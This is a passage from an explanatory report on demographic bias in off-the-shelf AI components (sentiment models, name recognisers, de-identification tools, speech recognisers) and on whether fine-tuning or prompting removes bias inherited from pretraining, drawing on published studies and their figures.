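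The institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software for discrimination before using it. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023), the institute accepted that the university had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on information from Proctorio. It ruled against the university on one point. The university had taken seven months to deal with Pocornie's complaint, and according to the magazine, the institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. In VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university apologised and said it would review its complaints procedure and reconsider whether to hold exams remotely.

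The institute later asked Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, whether statistical fairness tests could settle cases of this kind. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university's magazine Cursor, Weerts concludes that they can't on their own. The tests can measure a difference between groups, but they can't show whether it is justified or which people to compare. The choice of comparison group mattered in Amsterdam, where the university compared Pocornie with the other students taking the same exam. If a detector gives many people trouble, a dark-skinned student's number of problems can look ordinary in that comparison even though the detector works less well on dark skin.

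## Default models for text, names and speech

Developers can get a text model with even less effort than a face detector. In Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face, the command `pipeline("sentiment-analysis")` loads a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The command doesn't name a model, so the library downloads a default one and keeps a copy on the developer's computer, as Hugging Face's *Transformers, what can they do?* explains.

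The default model's sentiment scores depend heavily on country names. Hugging Face's model card for *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, a short document on how the model was made and where it fails, describes a test of the sentence "This film was filmed in COUNTRY" with different countries filled in. The model gave a probability of 0.89 that the sentence was positive when the country was France, and 0.08 when it was Afghanistan.

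### Where the default sentiment model comes from

The model contains three layers of other people's work. Google trained BERT, a language model, on books and Wikipedia. Hugging Face then trained DistilBERT, a smaller model, to imitate BERT, and fine-tuned it on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences that people had labelled as positive or negative. The resulting model correctly classifies 91.3% of the collection's test sentences, compared with 92.7% for a version built on the full BERT.

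The bias could have come from any of these stages. Wikipedia often mentions Afghanistan in articles about war, and film reviewers may mention it mostly when they discuss grim films. Someone could narrow down the source by repeating the last stage after removing all country names from the reviews. If the gap remained, it would have come from the earlier training.

The model is still popular. A May 2026 copy of Hugging Face's *DistilBERT release* shows 3.47 million beside it, probably the number of downloads in the previous month. In September 2023, Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* put monthly downloads at 3.73 million. Neither figure counts users, because one automated system that keeps starting on fresh machines can download the model thousands of times. Microsoft also offers the model in its own catalogue as *distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english*. Other people have fine-tuned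 at least 141 further models from it, according to the page for one of them, shahd882's *my-sentiment-model*.

Developers who rely on the default see a warning, which a user of Hugging Face's forum posted in *"No model was supplied..." message during import statement?*. It names the model that the library has chosen and adds that using a pipeline in production without specifying a model and its version "is not recommended". The user wondered whether everyone gets this warning and ignores it. The message doesn't mention bias, and a developer can remove the warning by copying the default model's name and version into the code, which then runs the same model. Hugging Face also describes the examples in its course as mostly for demonstration, but a developer who copies one into a product may not have read that far.

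### What the country example proves

The model must label every sentence "positive" or "negative", although a sentence about where a film was made is neither. It also outputs a probability, which could have been near 0.5 for every country. Instead, the odds were about 8 to 1 in favour of "positive" for France and 11.5 to 1 against for Afghanistan, so changing one word changed the odds by a factor of about 93. The lack of a neutral label does not explain why the result depends on the country.

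The sentence is also unlike most of the training data, since reviewers usually give opinions. That makes it a poor basis for estimating how often the model gets real film reviews wrong, because plenty of strong opinions in a review would probably outweigh the country name. It's a weaker defence of the model as a default, because developers who ask for "sentiment-analysis" may want to sort customer complaints or hotel reviews, which are also unlike film reviews and often mention places.

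A third objection is about the cause of the biased predictions. Hugging Face writes that they may target "underrepresented populations", but the pattern doesn't fit that description very well. Readers of Language Log tried the model in 2023, and one pointed out that India scored high in the film sentence. The model rated sentences about going out for Indian food as positive, but rated those about Polish food, Cantonese food and barbecue as at least 98% negative. Americans write a lot about barbecue, so a shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation. The model also rated "Let's go eat babies" as 97% positive, so some of its scores on short, odd sentences are unreliable.

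The fault looks more like a spurious correlation, similar to the one in Amazon's hiring tool. A developer can check for it by changing only the country, food or name in sentences from the product's own data.

### Robyn Speer's experiment

In July 2017, *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, from the word-meaning database ConceptNet, showed how easily this happens. Robyn Speer, who worked on ConceptNet, set out to build a sentiment classifier by making the most ordinary choice at every step.

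The main component was GloVe, a free set of word vectors built from a huge collection of web pages. A word vector is a list of numbers, 300 in this case, that a computer calculates from the words that appear near a given word, so words used in similar ways get similar lists. Speer took a standard list of positive and negative words, looked up their vectors, and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. It was right about 95% of the time on words from the list that were left out of its training. To score a sentence, the program averaged the scores of its words, with higher numbers meaning more positive.

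| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

These names and cuisines should have been neutral, but the classifier gave them a sentiment because their vectors resembled those of words on the positive or negative list. Speer had seen the same effect in an earlier analysis of restaurant reviews, where Mexican restaurants got lower scores for no good reason.

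Speer then scored 153 first names typical of white, Black, Hispanic and Arab or Muslim people. Ethnic group accounted for about 21% of the variation in the scores. Speer compared different sets of vectors using the F-statistic, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. It would be around 1 if ethnic group made no difference to the scores.

| Word vectors | Accuracy on sentiment words | F-statistic for names |
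|---|---|---|
| GloVe (web pages) | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec (Google News) | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 |

The model trained on news articles was no less biased than the one trained on web text. Numberbatch, which has a training step to remove some racist and sexist associations, was much less biased, though not free of bias. Speer concluded that there was no trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The results don't quite establish this conclusion, because Numberbatch, Speer's own project, also uses different source data from the other two, which may be why it was more accurate. But the experiment does show that a developer could have reduced bias without losing accuracy just by loading a different file.

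Speer also added 800 neutral words to the training list and got much the same results. This is further evidence that the lack of a neutral class is not the main problem, though Speer's classifier was much simpler than DistilBERT.

Some readers objected that nobody built real products this way. A month later, in ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017), Speer tried similar sentences on Perspective API, a Google service for spotting abusive comments. The service rated "Hello, my name is Emily" as 4% likely to be toxic and the same sentence with "Shaniqua" as 21% likely. It gave a sentence about Italian food 9% and one about Mexican food 29%.

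According to a later note on the ConceptNet blog, the Perspective team replied that the system had no inherent bias against non-white names, and that the higher scores came from the way it handled words missing from its vocabulary. All the typical white American names were in the vocabulary. If so, the names scored higher because they were under-represented, but people with those names would have got the same scores whatever the cause. The explanation also can't account for the result for "Mexican", a word that would surely have appeared in the English comments used to train the system.

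### Software that recognises names

Developers also usually download a model for name recognition, which marks the words in a text that refer to people, places or organisations. Companies use it to build databases and search engines, and to remove personal details from documents before storing or sharing them.

These components are often built on one another. Presidio, a free Microsoft tool for finding personal data, relies on spaCy, a free language library, to recognise names. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes how developers can run text through Presidio before it reaches a large language model, so that the model never receives customers' names. A developer who does this may never have heard of spaCy, but if spaCy misses a name, Presidio may leave it in the text that the model receives.

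In *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Mishra, He and Belli (2020) tested spaCy and Stanford CoreNLP, another popular library, on 123 first names from eight groups. They put the names into the same sentences, such as "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash", so any difference in the results had to come from the names.

| Names recognised as people | spaCy, small model | spaCy, large model | CoreNLP |
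|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 30.4% | 89.1% | 79.4% |
| Black men | 35.2% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| Hispanic women | 37.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| Hispanic men | 46.3% | 81.5% | 86.3% |
| Muslim women | 42.9% | 82.9% | 87.5% |
| Muslim men | 49.8% | 82.9% | 94.8% |
| White women | 55.7% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| White men | 77.3% | 92.6% | 96.9% |

All three did best on white names. The large spaCy model missed about 4% of white women's names and 22% of Black men's. The small model did poorly on every group's names, and a developer who chose it to save memory would have missed more than twice as many names overall. The test used 2018 and 2019 versions and first names alone, which are harder to recognise than full names.

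Training data is a likely cause. CoreNLP's developers trained it partly on a well-known collection of 1996 Reuters news stories, which contains far more male names than female ones and more white names than non-white ones. But the researchers also found that the models did worse on many non-white names than on "Syedtiastephen", a made-up name they could never have seen. If the models had never learned those names, they should have treated them like the made-up one, so they must have learned something misleading about some of them, perhaps that they usually refer to places.

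The researchers also trained their own name recognisers on different word vectors, including a later version of ConceptNet's. The vectors that had reduced bias in Speer's sentiment test increased it here. With GloVe, the recogniser found 89% of Black women's names and 97% of white women's. With ConceptNet's vectors, it found 70% and 96%, partly because five of the 16 Black women's names were missing from ConceptNet's vocabulary and the recogniser found missing names only 47% of the time. Even without those five, the rate for Black women's names works out at about 81%. A component corrected for bias in one task therefore needs a new test before a developer uses it for another.

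### Removing names from documents

Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022), in *Behind the Mask*, tested tools that companies use to remove personal data. They replaced the name in each of 32 messages from real customer-service chats with names from several American sources, then ran the messages through Presidio and two commercial services, from Amazon and Google. The first two sets in the table contain first names from mortgage applications, and within each set the researchers chose names that were about equally common in every group. The third contains the full names of members of Congress.

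| Names missed | Presidio | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1: Black | 29.5% | 20.0% | 18.1% |
| Set 1: Hispanic | 24.7% | 28.4% | 12.4% |
| Set 1: white | 20.0% | 21.3% | 18.5% |
| Set 2: Asian and Pacific Islander | 29.2% | 38.2% | 51.2% |
| Set 2: white | 25.8% | 25.3% | 18.6% |
| Congress: Asian and Pacific Islander | 11.7% | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Congress: Black | 9.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% |
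| Congress: Hispanic | 9.4% | 13.9% | 8.3% |
| Congress: white or other | 7.7% | 12.1% | 6.7% |

Google's service missed Asian first names almost three times as often as equally common white ones. But the group missed most often varied by tool. In the first set, Presidio missed Black names most often, while Amazon's service missed them slightly less often than white ones. That set had only 20 Black names, so a few unusual ones could have changed the result. On a fourth set, of names given to children born in New York, all three tools missed Black names most often. Google's missed 63% of Black girls' names and 25% of white boys'. Presidio, which is free, had the fewest significant gaps overall, but a company can't assume it will be fairer for its own customers.

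Some names are hard to recognise because they are also ordinary words. The tools missed 42% of first names with another meaning in English and 24% of the rest. Many of the hardest Asian names had only two letters, such as "In", "So" and "Do". But this doesn't explain the whole gap between groups. The tools missed "Blessing", a typically Black name, far more often than "Joy", and "Egypt" more often than "Georgia". They also missed Asian names more often than Hispanic and white names of the same length, at nearly every length.

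When name-removal software misses a name, that person loses protection that other people in the data get. Suppose a company runs the software on its support chats, then gives the chats to a contractor. The software has replaced most customers' names with placeholders, but one woman's name is still there, next to her order and her complaint about an unpaid bill. The contractor has no reason to look for names, because the company has said that it removed them. If someone later trains a language model on the chats, the model may reveal her details to strangers. Other details in the chats can identify people even when every name is removed, but a remaining name makes it easier.

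These errors are especially serious for hospitals. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) tested how well nine tools recognised names from 16 groups in 100 templates based on hospital discharge notes. Most tools had significant gaps in performance by race. On average, the tools recognised rare white names better than more common Asian ones.

The choice of tool mattered more than the patient's group. spaCy found 63% of the names, while flair, another free library, found 97% and had smaller gaps between races. spaCy had about twice as many stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where programmers use stars to mark projects they like. A hospital that picked spaCy, the more popular library, would have left more than ten times as many names in its records as one that picked flair.

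In a smaller test, fine-tuning spaCy on medical notes filled with a diverse set of names raised the share of names it found from 62% to 95%. Fine-tuning it on notes with only the most popular names, nearly all of them white, raised the share to just 74%. The diverse names barely narrowed spaCy's racial gap, however. The groups' detection rates differed from the average by 2.7 percentage points before fine-tuning and 2.4 points after. Detection improved for every group, and far fewer patients would have their names exposed, but a 2.4-point difference matters more when the tool misses 5% of names than when it misses 38%.

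### Newer name removers

Researchers were still finding large gaps in 2026, when Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues published *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*. They trained several models to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers from English medical notes. A BERT model found 99% of American identifiers, but between 75% and 83% when the researchers replaced them with identifiers typical of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali speakers. Presidio, scored only on the kinds of identifier it is designed to remove, found between 85% and 94%.

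A much larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, found at least 95% of the identifiers in every language, but it also removed a lot of text that identified nobody. Training the small BERT model on identifiers from all the languages worked better. It then found more than 99%, and at least 98% even for a language left out of its training. One program generated all the replacement identifiers from fixed lists, so real hospital records would probably be harder. Still, retraining a small model takes little computing power, and the result suggests that the original model failed because of its training data rather than its small size.

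In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a free model for removing personal data. In the model card, OpenAI warns that it may miss names more often when they are under-represented in the training data or follow unfamiliar conventions, and advises developers to test the model on their own kind of text.

California requires prosecutors to make their first decision about charges without seeing the race, skin colour or name of anyone involved. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested how well several tools removed such details from 1,067 police reports from across the United States. Presidio left at least one name in 71.3% of the reports and Privacy Filter in 66.6%, compared with 2.1% for bc2, which the researchers had built for this purpose on top of GPT-4.1.

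The comparison somewhat favors bc2, because the researchers improved it by studying its errors on the same reports. Privacy Filter is meant to find the names of private individuals, so it may have left some police officers' names in on purpose. A report also counts as a failure if the tool misses a single name. A tool that had a 5% chance of missing each mention, independently of the others, would leave a name in about 71% of reports with 24 mentions.

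However, a prosecutor can sometimes guess someone's race from a single name. Walia and colleagues did not report the results by ethnicity. If these tools miss Black or Asian names more often, as the older tests suggest, the names left visible will more often be the ones the law was meant to hide.

A company used Presidio to remove personal information from maths tutoring transcripts before supplying them. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that the tool had also missed 159 names of teachers and students in these transcripts. The paper doesn't break this result down by ethnicity either.

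### Speech recognisers

The Transformers library can also transcribe speech. According to a forum thread, *Default models for pipeline tasks*, a developer who didn't choose a speech model got wav2vec2-base-960h, which Facebook had trained on 960 hours of English audiobook recordings. Few customers on the phone speak the way people read audiobooks. Hugging Face's course instead uses Whisper large-v3, a free OpenAI model that many transcription products build on. A company can load it with one command, then add its own recording screen, summaries and search.

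The best-known test of speech recognisers dates back to 2020. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke and colleagues ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said the same phrases, so differences in grammar or vocabulary can't explain it. The services evidently had more trouble with Black speakers' pronunciation.

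Walia and colleagues say this is one of the audits that seem to have led suppliers to improve, and note that developers have since paid more attention to Black speech when they test new recognisers. The 2020 rates are therefore a poor guide to current products.

Whisper can also invent text. It writes a transcript one piece at a time, predicting each piece from the sound and the words so far, so during a long pause it may add a plausible sentence that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested it in 2023 on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of all transcribed segments contained invented phrases or sentences. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and it was higher for people who paused more.

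That difference is small for one segment, but a conversation has many. If each segment carried the same independent risk, the transcript of a 60-segment recording would have a 64% chance of containing an invention for a speaker with aphasia and a 52% chance for another speaker. More than a third of the inventions were harmful, such as those that added violence or a false claim about someone. A wrong word often looks odd in a transcript, but an invented sentence can read naturally, so a reader has to check the recording to catch it.

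In at least one medical product, readers couldn't check the transcript against the recording. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a tool from Nabla, which had fine-tuned Whisper to transcribe and summarise medical appointments. Nabla said it knew Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem. But its tool deleted the original audio, for what the company called data safety reasons, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in the transcript had to rely on memory.

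## Whether fine-tuning removes an inherited bias

Nabla fine-tuned Whisper before putting it into a medical product, and many other developers train a downloaded model further on their own data. If this training removed the model's biases, developers could concentrate on their own small dataset and worry less about the huge one used to pretrain the model. When a pretrained model's bias survives fine-tuning, researchers call it "bias transfer". Some have found it in nearly every test they ran, while others have found that it hardly matters.

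### Why a bias can survive

The reason is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It then turns the score into a probability p, with a score of 0 giving 50%. During training, the computer compares p with the correct answer y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and changes the weights a little:

new weights = old weights − rate × (p − y) × inputs

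The rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Because the formula multiplies the error by the inputs, a weight doesn't change when its input is zero.

Suppose a downloaded model predicts whether a face is old from two inputs, a measure of grey hair and a value that is 1 for men and 0 for women. The weights are (1, 2). The second weight is a bias, because it makes the model more likely to classify any man as old. A developer now fine-tunes the model on pictures of women only, so the second input is always 0. One picture shows a young woman with a grey-hair value of 3. Her score is 3, and the model wrongly gives a 95% probability that she is old. At a learning rate of 0.1, the training step changes the weights by −0.1 × 0.95 × (3, 0), or about (−0.29, 0), and they become (0.71, 2). More such steps would not change the second weight, because its input is 0 in every picture. The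 finished product therefore still adds 2 to a man's score, which makes the odds of "old" about seven times as high as for a woman with the same hair.

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives the general argument. Each training step adds a multiple of some new example to the weights, so training can't change them in any direction at right angles to all the new examples. At least one such direction exists whenever there are fewer examples than inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, and a developer may have only a thousand pictures for fine-tuning.

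Adding young and old men in equal numbers would gradually remove the bias in the age example. If each step averaged over equal numbers of young and old men with no grey hair, the second weight would take roughly 30 steps to fall from 2 to 1 and about 125 to fall to 0.1. A short training run would therefore leave some of the bias.

Real networks are nonlinear and have many layers. A change in an early layer alters the input to every later layer, so fine-tuning can affect features that never appear in the new data. The argument therefore shows only that a bias can survive fine-tuning.

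### A yellow square and an age test

To test whether fine-tuning removes an inherited bias, Salman and colleagues added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, so that a model trained on them would associate the square with dogs. They then fine-tuned the model on other datasets without squares and measured how often adding a square to a picture turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

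They fine-tuned in two ways. In the first, they froze the network, leaving its weights unchanged, and trained only a new last layer. This takes little compute, and it is close to the linear example because the last layer is a linear model whose inputs are the frozen network's outputs. In the second, they trained every layer.

They also tested a more realistic bias. They chose 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, and 1,000 each of young men and old women from CelebA, a collection of labelled celebrity photographs, and trained a model to tell old faces from young ones. The model learned to use gender as a cue for age. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 other faces, either all women or 2,500 from each of the four groups.

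| Bias and new data | Only the last layer retrained | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square, none in the new data | Survived | Survived, but weaker |
| Yellow square, spread evenly over the new data | Partly survived | Removed |
| Gender as a cue for age, women only | Survived | Survived |
| Gender as a cue for age, balanced groups | Survived | Survived |

Balancing the new data removed the effect of the planted square only when the researchers retrained all the layers. In the age test, balancing didn't remove the bias even when they retrained all the layers. A second base model, trained on equal numbers from each group, was less sensitive to gender after the same fine-tuning, so the extra bias must have come from the first base model. The bias may have persisted because the first base model had already learned the same task. A model that can already tell old from young makes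 few large errors on the new pictures, and small errors change its weights only slightly. Salman and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The yellow-square results also depend on the network. The main experiments used ResNet-18, a small standard image model. When the researchers retrained every layer, the other networks they tried were less affected by the square. The number of squares in ImageNet did not clearly affect how much of the bias survived, so the number of biased pictures in a base dataset may be a poor guide to the risk to products built on it.

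ImageNet has biases that nobody added deliberately. For example, a model trained on it tends to predict "chain-link fence" when someone lays a fence pattern over a picture of something else. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles with no fence category. A fence pattern still pushed the model's predictions heavily towards one class, whichever layers they had retrained. The pattern had no such effect on a model trained on CIFAR-10 alone. A developer would have to know about this bias to balance the new data against it, and few would think to check for it.

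### How much new data it takes

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They retrained every layer of a similar network, ResNet-50, and looked for changes to the fine-tuning data that would remove a bias while keeping the benefits of pretraining.

The researchers trained a base model to tell men from women, which made it rely heavily on cues to gender. They also trained three comparison models, one each to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They fine-tuned all four on 1,024 CelebA pictures to recognise 11 other attributes, then measured the difference between women and men in false positives, such as earrings that weren't there. The gender-trained model showed the largest difference for four attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. For each of the other seven, at least one comparison model showed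 a difference as large or larger.

The choice of base mattered more when the new data linked the attribute closely to gender, and when the attribute was harder to see than gender. Its effect shrank with more data and disappeared at around 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. A model with no pretraining was less biased when data was scarce, but also much less accurate.

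More data doesn't help if it has the same skew. Wang and Russakovsky repeated the comparison on the part of the COCO collection of everyday scenes where objects were most closely linked to gender. Fine-tuning on 10,000 pictures instead of 1,000 made the choice of base model matter more. They suspect the model did better on such skewed data by continuing to use gender as a cue.

They measured accuracy with AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the model scores a random picture with the attribute higher than a random picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

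The next table shows their results for bags under the eyes with MoCo, a popular base model. In the test pictures, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. The researchers changed that share only in the fine-tuning data, either by choosing different pictures or by giving some existing ones more weight.

| Women's share of fine-tuning pictures with eye bags | AUC, different pictures | Extra false positives for men | AUC, reweighted pictures | Extra false positives for men |
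|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.89 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.89 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

Going from 20% to 30% with different pictures removed about two-fifths of the gap and did not measurably reduce accuracy. Reweighting reduced the gap less but needs no new pictures. In both cases, the best fine-tuning data had a different mix of people from the test data, and copying the real mix would have left the largest gap.

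### When the base model has never seen a group

Wang and Russakovsky tested under-representation separately. They split a category into two kinds (for example, "light hair" might include blond and brown) and trained one base model on the first kind and another on the second. They then fine-tuned both models on 128 pictures, with equal numbers of each kind among the positive examples. On the second kind, the model first trained on the other kind scored 0.124 lower in AUC, meaning it ranked about 12 more of every 100 pairs of pictures in the wrong order. With 1,024 pictures, the gap shrank to 0.036.

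They then made the second kind rare in the fine-tuning data too, at 10% of the positive examples. Raising its share to 30% made up for the worse base in 6 of 12 such pairs with 128 pictures, and in 8 of 12 with 1,024.

Their most realistic test used 15 kinds of household object from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of homes at different income levels. The fine-tuning set had only 128 pictures, 90% from COCO and 10% from Dollar Street. One base model was trained on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from rich countries, and the other on GeoDE, which is more geographically varied.

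| Base model | Dollar Street share of fine-tuning pictures | Accuracy on Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10% | 8.4% |
| GeoDE | 10% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet | 20% | 21.7% |

Swapping about 13 pictures helped more than switching to the more varied base. At 10%, the set had fewer Dollar Street pictures than objects to learn, so the model can't have seen every object in an ordinary home from that collection. The first few examples of something are probably far more useful than later ones.

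None of these models was fit for use. A model's response counted as correct if any of its first five answers was right, and the best model still failed on nearly four pictures in five. If the models were choosing among COCO's 80 objects, random guessing would have scored about 6%, a little below the ImageNet model's 8.4%. The comparison also doesn't show that the base stops mattering, because the GeoDE model might have improved just as much with the extra pictures. Wang and Russakovsky used one network design throughout, and they expect other kinds of bias, such as stereotypes, to behave differently.

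They suggest that freezing layers led Salman and colleagues to a more pessimistic conclusion. That explains the yellow square result fairly well, but it cannot explain the age test, where the bias survived full retraining on 10,000 balanced faces.

### Text classifiers

Researchers working on text had a similar disagreement. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) tested whether developers upstream could correct a model once for everyone who later fine-tunes it. They used RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, and included hate speech detection among their tasks. Hate speech detectors often flag harmless sentences like "I am a Muslim" because the word "Muslim" appears in so many hateful ones.

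The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on one hate-speech dataset with a penalty for relying on the names of groups. They measured that reliance by removing a group's name and checking how much the prediction changed. They then replaced the last layer and fine-tuned the model on a second dataset without the penalty, as a downstream developer might. The table shows how far each group's false positive rate was from the average, summed across groups, on about 77,000 test sentences. Lower is better. Gab is a social network and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum.

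| Second dataset | No first dataset | First dataset, no penalty | First dataset, with penalty | Penalty on the second dataset instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The upstream correction partly survived fine-tuning. But most of the improvement over a model with no first dataset came from the extra training, not the penalty, and applying the penalty downstream worked much better. Dialect was an exception. A toxic-post detector flagged 21% of tweets in African American English, all of which the researchers treated as harmless. It flagged 19% when its base model had been corrected upstream, while correcting the detector downstream didn't help at all.

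Jin and colleagues also tried freezing the corrected model so that fine-tuning couldn't undo the correction. This reduced the bias in one of three tests and made it worse in the other two, so freezing a corrected model is not a reliable way to keep it fair. They think a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task, so its last layer relies on simple cues such as the name of a group.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that altering a model before fine-tuning made little difference to its bias afterwards. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to guess people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and to spot toxic remarks among about 130,000 comments by Wikipedia editors. Before fine-tuning, they altered the model in several ways, including a standard method for removing bias from its word representations. That method reduced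 bias in the pretrained model, but the fine-tuned occupation classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

They also trained a classifier without pretraining. It had almost the same pattern of gaps across occupations as the pretrained one, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. It must have learned these gaps from the biographies. In a statistical comparison, the share of women in an occupation's biographies explained the gaps far better than the pretrained model's own bias did.

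Using equal numbers of men's and women's biographies for each occupation barely changed the gaps. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated much of the work with BERT and found the same. Men's and women's biographies still used different words, even without pronouns. When the researchers deleted the 75 words whose representations were closest to "he" or "she", the pretrained model's bias fell for every occupation.

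The Wikipedia comments gave a different result. Steed and colleagues deleted every mention of terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data, but the pretrained model kept nearly the same biases and still rated the single word "gay" as toxic. A model without pretraining no longer showed this pattern, but its accuracy was 67%, compared with 94% for the pretrained model. This is much like the linear example, where the weight for men stayed at 2 because the new data had no men. A developer who tries to be neutral by deleting all mentions of a group may leave the pretrained model's associations untouched.

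The two teams' results are compatible. Steed and colleagues changed the model's representations of words, then trained it on very large datasets with plenty of biased examples from which it could relearn the bias. Jin and colleagues changed how the model used certain words in a decision, then trained it to make nearly the same decision on another dataset. The Gab dataset was also much smaller, at about 27,000 posts. An upstream correction seems most likely to last when the new task is close to the old one and the new data is too small to overwrite it. An upstream bias probably lasts under the same conditions.

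### Large language models

Many developers now adapt a large language model without training it. They write a prompt that describes the task, perhaps with some examples, and leave the weights unchanged.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four open models on 3,160 sentences with two occupations and a pronoun. In "The plumber called the nurse because she was late", for example, the model has to choose who "she" is, though it could be either person. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They measured this first from the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, then again after giving it the task in a prompt. The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model.

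A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way, but it doesn't measure the size of the bias. If a prompt halved every gap, the correlation would still be 1. The average gap for the largest model, Llama 3 70B, fell from 22 to 10 percentage points with a prompt. The bias also depended on whether the sentence was ambiguous. Llama 3 8B had an average gap of 49 points when either answer was possible but 7 points when the sentence made the answer clear. A product may therefore show little bias when it sorts clearly written records but more when the text is ambiguous.

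The researchers then tried to remove the bias with better prompts. These are results for Llama 3 8B.

| Prompt | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 27.8 points |
| With an instruction to avoid bias | 25.8 points |
| Model first explains possible stereotypes | 29.0 points |
| 100 examples that contradict stereotypes, mostly for the worst occupations | 15.1 points |
| Occupations first replaced by neutral placeholders | 5.7 points |

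The placeholder method worked well in this model, although accuracy on clear sentences that fit the stereotype fell from 98% to 91%. It weakened the pattern much less in the other three models.

Most models that developers prompt have already had a kind of fine-tuning called instruction tuning, in which the supplier trains them on example requests and good answers. In Sivakumar and colleagues' test, this reduced the average gap from 41 to 34 points in Mistral 7B and from 31 to 29 in Falcon 40B. The pattern across occupations hardly changed, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98.

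*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a much larger study published in November, reached a similar conclusion. It examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, and included models trained on 25 different mixes of data. Social biases appeared very early in pretraining, and their overall level stayed about the same through the later stages, though a few kinds shifted slightly. *How far can bias go?* (2024) traces bias to imbalances in the pretraining text, which the model it tested amplified.

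Comparing a model before and after instruction tuning doesn't fully show which stage a bias came from, because the pretraining and instruction data may contain the same stereotypes. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a better design. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models on each other's instruction data, then checked whether models were more alike when they shared pretraining or when they shared instruction data. They concluded that biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies them, though they studied reasoning errors, not demographic bias. The same swap would be a good way to trace a bias against a demographic group.

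These results do not necessarily contradict Steed and colleagues, who found that the fine-tuning data mattered most. A classifier of biographies learns one narrow task from hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, each of which can teach it a link between gender and an occupation. Instruction data covers thousands of unrelated requests, few of which mention gender-stereotyped occupations such as plumber or nurse. Sivakumar and colleagues also note that the earlier studies used one measure of bias before fine-tuning and another afterwards, which could have hidden a connection.

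### Adapters and smaller copies

Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers train an adapter instead. The most common kind, LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small set of adjustments to them. If frozen weights preserve bias, models trained with adapters should be less fair than fully fine-tuned ones.

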